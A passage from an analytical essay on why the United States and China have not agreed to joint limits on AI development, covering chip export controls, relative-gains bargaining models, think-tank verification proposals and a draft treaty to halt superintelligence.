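A refusal over relative gains has four signs: it persists despite good verification, concerns how the gains are divided, ends when someone rebalances the terms, and weakens when war becomes too destructive to fight. These signs can only be checked against an actual offer. Neither government seems to have proposed a detailed joint limit on AI development, so we cannot learn much from the signs about why none exists. But the United States has refused for years to sell its best chips to willing Chinese buyers, a trade that would enrich both sides.

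Restricting chip sales to China is expensive. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. A government that cared only about its own country's income would have allowed the sales.

The United States became more willing to sell AI chips to China when it got better terms. Washington let H20 sales resume that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. If a shipment is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, a fee that moves 1 from the buyer to the American government makes the deal worth 4 to each, which a government with any r below 1 will accept. But Trump did not offer the best chips at any price, and in November 2026 Bessent said that the H200 was still the most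 advanced chip China could buy. Money cannot undo what a rival learns to do with a chip, and Fearon's argument about dividing the gains is weakest in such cases.

Washington could have allowed the sales and still worried about relative gains. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Officials have therefore defended both selling and refusing to sell as ways to stay ahead, so their statements about the lead are poor evidence of how much it matters to them unless we also look at what they were willing to give up for it. Beijing's behaviour fits Waltz's argument about dependence. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

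The evidence is mixed on whether verifying civilian use would ease US chip restrictions. The November rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because the Commerce Department judged that they did not pose the same threat to national security. A government that resented every Chinese gain would be unlikely to make that exception. But the rule stops Chinese labs from training models, and nothing in the exemption suggests that those labs could get the chips by proving their purposes were civilian. Washington seems to fear the models themselves, regardless of who trains them.

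The last sign counts against Powell's explanation. China's stock of warheads grew from a little over 200 in 2020 to more than 600, which made a war with the United States more destructive for both. By Powell's reasoning, concern about a Chinese lead should have faded, but the controls grew tighter. Washington may think AI could weaken nuclear retaliation, or it may fear harm short of war, such as the cyberattacks that Bessent mentioned. A third possibility, closer to Grieco's view, is that a government still cares about rank when an attack is out of the question.

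Enforcement has been much weaker than the policy. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace Biden's worldwide licensing rule, but did nothing until November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to foreign data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Reuters ties the timing of the new rule to press reports of smuggling and to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving an executive at one of Nvidia's partners. The delay may mean that officials did not believe a Chinese lead would be fatal.

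Some American officials talk as if losing the AI race to China would be as bad as a shared catastrophe. In *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Gonzalez (2026) reports that Bessent said on 9 September that "nothing else would matter" if China won. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this attitude is an enmity of 1, where a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster that ruins everyone. Two months later, Bessent spoke about shared risks at a dinner in New York. He may have changed his emphasis to suit each audience, but the two statements conflict only if one takes the first literally.

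### Five explanations compared

Concern about relative gains can explain why the United States and China have not agreed to joint limits on AI development. So can other factors, including fear of cheating, doubt about the danger, company interests, and the usefulness of the race as an argument against regulation. Each explanation implies a different pattern in the rest of the record.

| Explanation | Bans on the best chips | Pledges on human control and the incident channel | No joint limits on AI development |
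|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | Expected | Possible, because neither side falls behind | Expected |
| Fear of cheating | Expected if buyers may pass chips to the army | Surprising, unless cheating would bring little | Expected |
| Doubt about the danger | Not expected | Surprising, unless they cost almost nothing | Expected |
| Company interests | Nvidia loses, Anthropic gains | No clear prediction | Expected |
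| Race as an argument against regulation | Not needed | Harmless to companies | Expected |

The absence of limits fits every explanation in the table, so it cannot help us choose among them. The chip bans are more useful evidence, and they favour the relative-gains explanation.

Fear of cheating is still likely to be a serious obstacle to anything more ambitious. Amodei put verification at the centre of the proposal, and the embedded evaluators are meant to provide it inside American companies. Nobody has said how they would work in a Chinese laboratory, or whether Washington would let Chinese inspectors into an American one. The chip smuggling is a discouraging precedent, because the Commerce Department could not keep track of chips that American firms had designed and sold, and counting the chips in a rival's data centres would be harder. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies, because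 an inspector who can confirm that a lab is not training a forbidden model may learn how it trains the permitted ones. But the two governments are not yet arguing about inspectors, as they would be if fear of cheating were the only obstacle.

Doubt about the danger of AI explains Washington's reluctance to cooperate better in 2025 than in 2026. The Trump administration mocked worry about AI safety in Paris, so it had little reason to seek a treaty on it. By the following autumn, though, its Treasury secretary was setting up an alert system for AI incidents, which would be pointless if the administration expected none. According to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September 2026 because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is a different objection from doubting the danger. Chinese leaders have expressed less doubt in public, and Xi told the Communist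 Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Unless such statements are only for show, doubt is a weak explanation for China's side of the record.

Companies influence policy, but they disagree about export controls. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025. Anthropic wants them tighter. The government has given each company part of what it asked for. Commercial pressure probably does not decide policy, since Nvidia, the most valuable company in the industry, failed for years to win approval to sell China its best products. The companies' interests are more alike on limits to their own models, which would burden all of them. Anthropic is a partial exception, although its proposal would also slow its competitors.

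Abiri offers the fifth explanation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 essay. He argues that governments have convinced themselves that they must remove safeguards to stay ahead, although leads do not last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He thinks the belief survives because it suits technology companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who prefer a simple story. If each government cites the other as its reason not to regulate, neither regulates, and both end up less safe.

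Several facts from 2025 support him. In March OpenAI told the White House that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. That summer, supporters of a bill to stop the states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years cited competition with China. Those laws included rules on faked sexual images and child protection, which have almost no bearing on who builds the strongest model. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban, but in December Trump signed an order against state AI laws, again citing the need to win the race.

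These cases show that people use the race as an excuse, but not that it is only an excuse. A company that wants no regulation will cite China whether or not China is a threat, just as American officials who disliked SALT I could always complain about verification. The chip controls are the best evidence that the race is more than an excuse, because they impose costs on American companies to protect the American lead, which a desire to avoid regulation would not explain.

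China's rules also weaken the idea that a race forces governments to deregulate. Since August 2023, companies have had to put chatbots and similar services through a security assessment and register them before offering them to the Chinese public. The rules mainly cover political content and don't address a model that escapes control. Still, they delay products, and Beijing kept them while its companies were trying to catch up. American states have also regulated AI. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could build trust with China first if federal cooperation is slow.

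Both governments are also starting with subjects easier than AI. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade was easier to make progress on than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. Officials held the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade on 13 November, and a working group on agriculture is due to meet soon.

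## Which agreements can rivals accept while they compete?

Farm trade is an easy subject for rivals to agree on because neither government has much reason to fear what the other will do with its soybeans. AI is harder because almost anything that improves one country's AI could worry the other. Negotiators who want a government to sign despite its concern about a rival's gains can change the agreement's terms, timing or subject.

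### Five ways to balance a deal

A refuses the deal that gives A 3 and B 5 once its relative-gains weight, r, exceeds 0.6. Changing the payoffs can raise that limit.

| Change to the deal | A gets | B gets | Highest r at which A signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B pays A 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| The two share the gains equally | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| They add a second deal, worth 5 to A and 3 to B | 8 | 8 | 1 |
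| They drop a clause worth 1 to A and 3 to B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Equal shares and compensation both narrow the gap between the payoffs. Compensation is especially effective with a fearful government, because A counts each unit B hands over as both its own gain and its rival's loss. At an r of 0.8, the original deal is worth −1 to A, and a payment of about 0.56 is enough for A to accept it. The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries was compensation of this kind.

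A concession offered in return for cooperation should not itself add to a rival's power. Under a "chips for safety" bargain, Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States should reject this bargain. The chips would increase what China gains from the agreement, but also its chance of overtaking the United States. Washington could more safely offer lower tariffs or access to AI that runs in American data centres. Beijing may not want that access, since it is trying to depend less on American technology.

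Linking issues adds payoffs from another subject to a deal, or makes refusing the deal worse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get one. Suppose A is China, and Washington would respond to a refusal by cutting off goods, so that China loses 4 and the United States loses 2. China now compares 3 − 5r with −4 + 2r, and signs at any r up to 1. If China retaliates, as its 2025 restrictions on rare earths showed it can, and each side loses 4, the limit falls to about 0.78.

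Linkage also gives the two sides more to quarrel about. According to Singer, the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. The two delegations had come to negotiate different things, though one failed meeting is weak evidence.

Small reciprocal steps reduce what a government loses if the other side stops halfway, without changing the final terms. In the Baruch Plan example, a government that stood to gain 4 or lose 10 by moving first should refuse if it put the chance of collapse above 29%. If the two sides divide the same plan into ten equal steps, and each waits for the other to match it, the first mover can lose only 1. It should then start unless it thinks collapse is more than 80% likely. Steps work badly when a single step could be decisive, or when the danger arrives before the last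 step is complete.

Rivals can also limit cooperation to matters that give neither side much advantage over the other, as when they drop the clause worth 1 to one side and 3 to the other. The chance of domination then barely rises, so under the condition that weighs catastrophe against domination, even a modest cut in the chance of catastrophe justifies signing.

### Which safety research is safe to share?

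Safety research can also give one rival an advantage over another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research for four risks: cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. A government may dislike even a general advance if it had hoped to make it alone.

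| Area | What could go wrong | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about chips and models | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner builds in a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed facts, develop the tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to suit their own companies | Write down what both sides already know |
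| Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster | The same chips and software can serve harmful projects | Share only testing software, or use a common system on which each can watch the other |
| Evaluations, or tests of what models can do | Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability also make it more useful | Test for false or biased content and leave out weapons and cyberattacks |

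Bucknall and colleagues concluded that research on verification and shared protocols would be less challenging for rivals than work on infrastructure or evaluations, though they did not advise governments to avoid infrastructure or evaluations. Their clearest historical precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States was able to give the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

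Bucknall and colleagues ranked areas of cooperation by risk and did not try to measure the benefits, so the least risky areas may not be where cooperation would do the most good. Tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons are valuable because the subjects are dangerous, but that danger also makes governments hesitate to share them. Verification research is attractive because it reveals little if the partners choose the tools carefully, and larger agreements would depend on it.

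Scientists already cooperate much more than their governments do. Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author. Cooperation is easier for university scientists because they rarely know the secrets of AI companies or armies.

### Sharing practice, slowing down and checking

American think tanks have proposed several uses for the new dialogue with China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the most cautious proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which the Brookings Institution published in July. They want technical officials to meet regularly and compare how they test for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls, China's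 open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

MacCarthy and Schonander insist that each government in the talks should adopt a precaution because it thinks the precaution wise, rather than negotiate for something in return. They cite the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The leaders negotiated when to announce the policy, but each already intended to follow it. A government with a high r should find talks like these as easy to accept as that statement was.

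The talks could change each side's estimate of the danger, which is p in the shared-loss model. That may matter a lot if Chinese officials come to believe that their own companies' models could escape control. But parallel action can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, where better information about testing will only make both sides race a little more safely.

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress called for talks about the speed of AI development. It recommended a working group on pacing, a statement by both presidents, a joint definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, and an "AI red phone", which resembles the incident channel the two governments have since agreed to set up. The definition is a plausible place to begin, because China's state broadcaster had already asked the Americans in a post to separate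 genuine threats from mere technological competition. It would separate dangers that harm both sides from gains that each side fears the other will make. Either government could still make the definition useless by classifying everything it wanted to keep as competition.

The think tank's boldest recommendation is that both countries publish their latest research on *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It argues that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage, and that the United States might gain from publishing even if China didn't, because Chinese models would be less likely to escape control. This is probably true of some research, but Bucknall and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also improved performance. If publishing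 a method reduced risk by an amount worth 2 to each country and also gave China product improvements worth 1, an American government would publish it only if the government's own r were at most about 0.67.

IFP, the Institute for Progress, concentrates on verification. In a 2026 report, it proposes that Washington and the AI industry build tools that could check an agreement later, whether or not anyone ever signs one. Few people work in the field, barely 50 worldwide even on optimistic estimates. The methods include:

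- meters on a data centre's power supply, which may show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one;
- chips that can report what they are doing without revealing the data;
- spot checks that repeat a small sample of a data centre's computations;
- a trusted AI system that inspects secret files, reports only whether the other side has kept the agreement, and then wipes its memory.

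All of these would raise the chance of catching a cheat while revealing less. Coe and Vaynman think the trade-off between those two aims prevents most arms control. None of the methods is ready, and the power meters may work only until someone disguises training as ordinary use. IFP therefore wants a competition in which teams receive real computing clusters, agree to mock treaties and win prizes for breaking them undetected.

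IFP expects American government involvement to speed up the work, but concedes that it could make other governments trust the tools less. Bucknall and colleagues point out that partners are more likely to trust and use a method they developed together. IFP still thinks speed probably matters more than international support. That may be right for a prototype, but winning an American competition is unlikely to persuade Beijing to let an American device into its data centres.

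In the same report, IFP also recommends that Washington extend its lead, which is meant to give it time and bargaining power. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that its models are about eight months ahead, a lead that tighter controls could extend to more than two years. Although better verification would make China more willing to sign a deal, a two-year gap would make it less willing to accept one that fixed the gap in place.

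### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt AI progress until superintelligence can be made safe, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. The draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used in a *training run*, the computation that creates a model.

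| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban's threshold would be below the amount of computation companies had already used to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

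To enforce the limits, governments would track the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a site open to inspection. A cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

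Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. A council would run the system, with the United States and China each holding a veto. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

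Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", costs industry a great deal and may leak sensitive information. They argue that racing is worse, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Their case depends heavily on that figure. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 and Chinese domination as a loss of 50, and the treaty would remove the risk of extinction entirely, Washington should accept a rise of up to 20 percentage points in the chance of Chinese domination when the extinction risk is 10%, but only up to 2 points when it is 1%.

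They don't expect governments to sign soon, and they outline small steps towards the treaty. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Next they would exchange confidential yearly lists of their most powerful systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. They would accept limits only after testing ways to verify chip use. The early steps carry little risk for either side. Exchanging the lists would be the hardest of them, since a rival could also use a list to choose targets for sabotage.

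### Does a freeze keep the gap or close it?

The answer depends on what the two sides freeze. In an invented example, American AI has an ability of 100, Chinese AI has 80, and each gains 20 a year. After two years they would stand as follows:

| Rule | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| Both stop today | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Both go at half speed | 120 | 100 | 20 |
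| Both stop at 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The country that is ahead should prefer a freeze at today's levels, while the one that is behind should prefer a common ceiling above them. The same disagreement arose in nuclear arms control, where the Soviet Union refused a freeze until it had caught up. A high ceiling, like the one the superpowers agreed to in 1974, would be the easiest compromise on AI too. But it would let both countries build more powerful systems, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can predict which system will be the first dangerous one.

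Their own draft doesn't fit neatly into any row. It leaves today's models running, so American companies could go on offering better ones than their Chinese competitors, but the United States would give up the chance to use its extra chips to pull further ahead. It could also lose its existing lead if Chinese spies copied the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the best American model, because a freeze would stop American labs from replacing it with a better one.

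An American could therefore support a slowdown but oppose this treaty. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States could do both because its advantage is mainly in chips, about nine to one, and only secondarily in research, where it leads by a few months. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for putting AI to work in the economy and the armed forces. American labs could use twice as much computing power for research as China, extend their lead, and still have plenty for safety and security.

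That would give a Chinese official a good argument against agreeing. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that a country that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma was speaking to the *Global Times*, which tends to publish such views, but Parrack's figures support the suspicion that pacing could leave China further behind.

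China may still have reasons to accept a pause. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's rejection of a pause in September reflected the rivalry at the time, and that its position may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party probably fears an accident in a hurried American lab more than one in a Chinese lab, because it believes it has its own companies under control. If so, a pause that binds American companies would protect China from a danger it cannot otherwise control, which is worth something even to a government stuck in second place.

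Rivals' expectations about the gap between them matter as much as its present size. If Washington expects automated research to widen its lead and Beijing expects to catch up, each will think a freeze would keep it from winning, and both will refuse. A freeze should appeal most when each side fears that the other is about to pull away, or when neither trusts its own forecast.

### Secrets, spillovers and cheating

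Under the draft treaty, a company planning a medium-sized training run would have to submit all its code and data to an international body, which would share information about the run with both governments. Inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they saw. The side with better methods has more to lose from this, so inspection would itself narrow the gap. One reply is that partners can verify a claim without learning much else. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The INF Treaty's sensor at the Soviet factory gate worked on the same principle.

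For AI, methods of verifying an agreement without revealing much else are still mostly undeveloped. Leicht and Singer write that the science of verification is young and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, their plan relies on people with physical access to the chips, which is the kind of inspection that reveals most.

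Shared safety work can also help a rival build better AI. For example, developers used to test how well a model could reason by telling it to "think step by step", and this improved the answers so much that some companies built the instruction into their products. Singer proposes sharing the general methods for testing models while withholding both the prompts that draw out dangerous information and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. That protects the most sensitive material but makes it harder for each side to judge whether the other's tests are any good. Warnings about accidents are easier to share, because a government can describe what went wrong without explaining how to build the system.

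A freeze also rewards whoever secretly breaks it. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 370 in three years. If they cut it tenfold each year, as IFP thinks possible, the project will need 10, far too few for inspectors to find. This is why the draft also bans research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban. An American engineer who exposed a secret project would probably be safer than a Chinese one, so the same rule could constrain the United States more than China.

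Coe and Vaynman's condition shows what monitoring would have to achieve. Suppose the agreement saves each side 10, a secret attempt costs 0.5, and success would bring a decisive advantage worth 200. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, even certain detection won't deter it, because the expected gain of 19.5 exceeds the 10 the cheat could lose. If the chance of success is only 2%, a 35% chance of detection is enough to deter it. So the best reply to the objection is that controls on chips make cheating unlikely to succeed even when inspectors miss it, because a hidden project would have few chips, old methods and no contact with other researchers.

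A country could still cheat by expelling the inspectors and racing with the chips it already has. Concentrating the chips in known places would make them easier to disable, and Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country shut down the other's clusters. They acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be even safer, since a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the looser version so that people could keep using existing AI.
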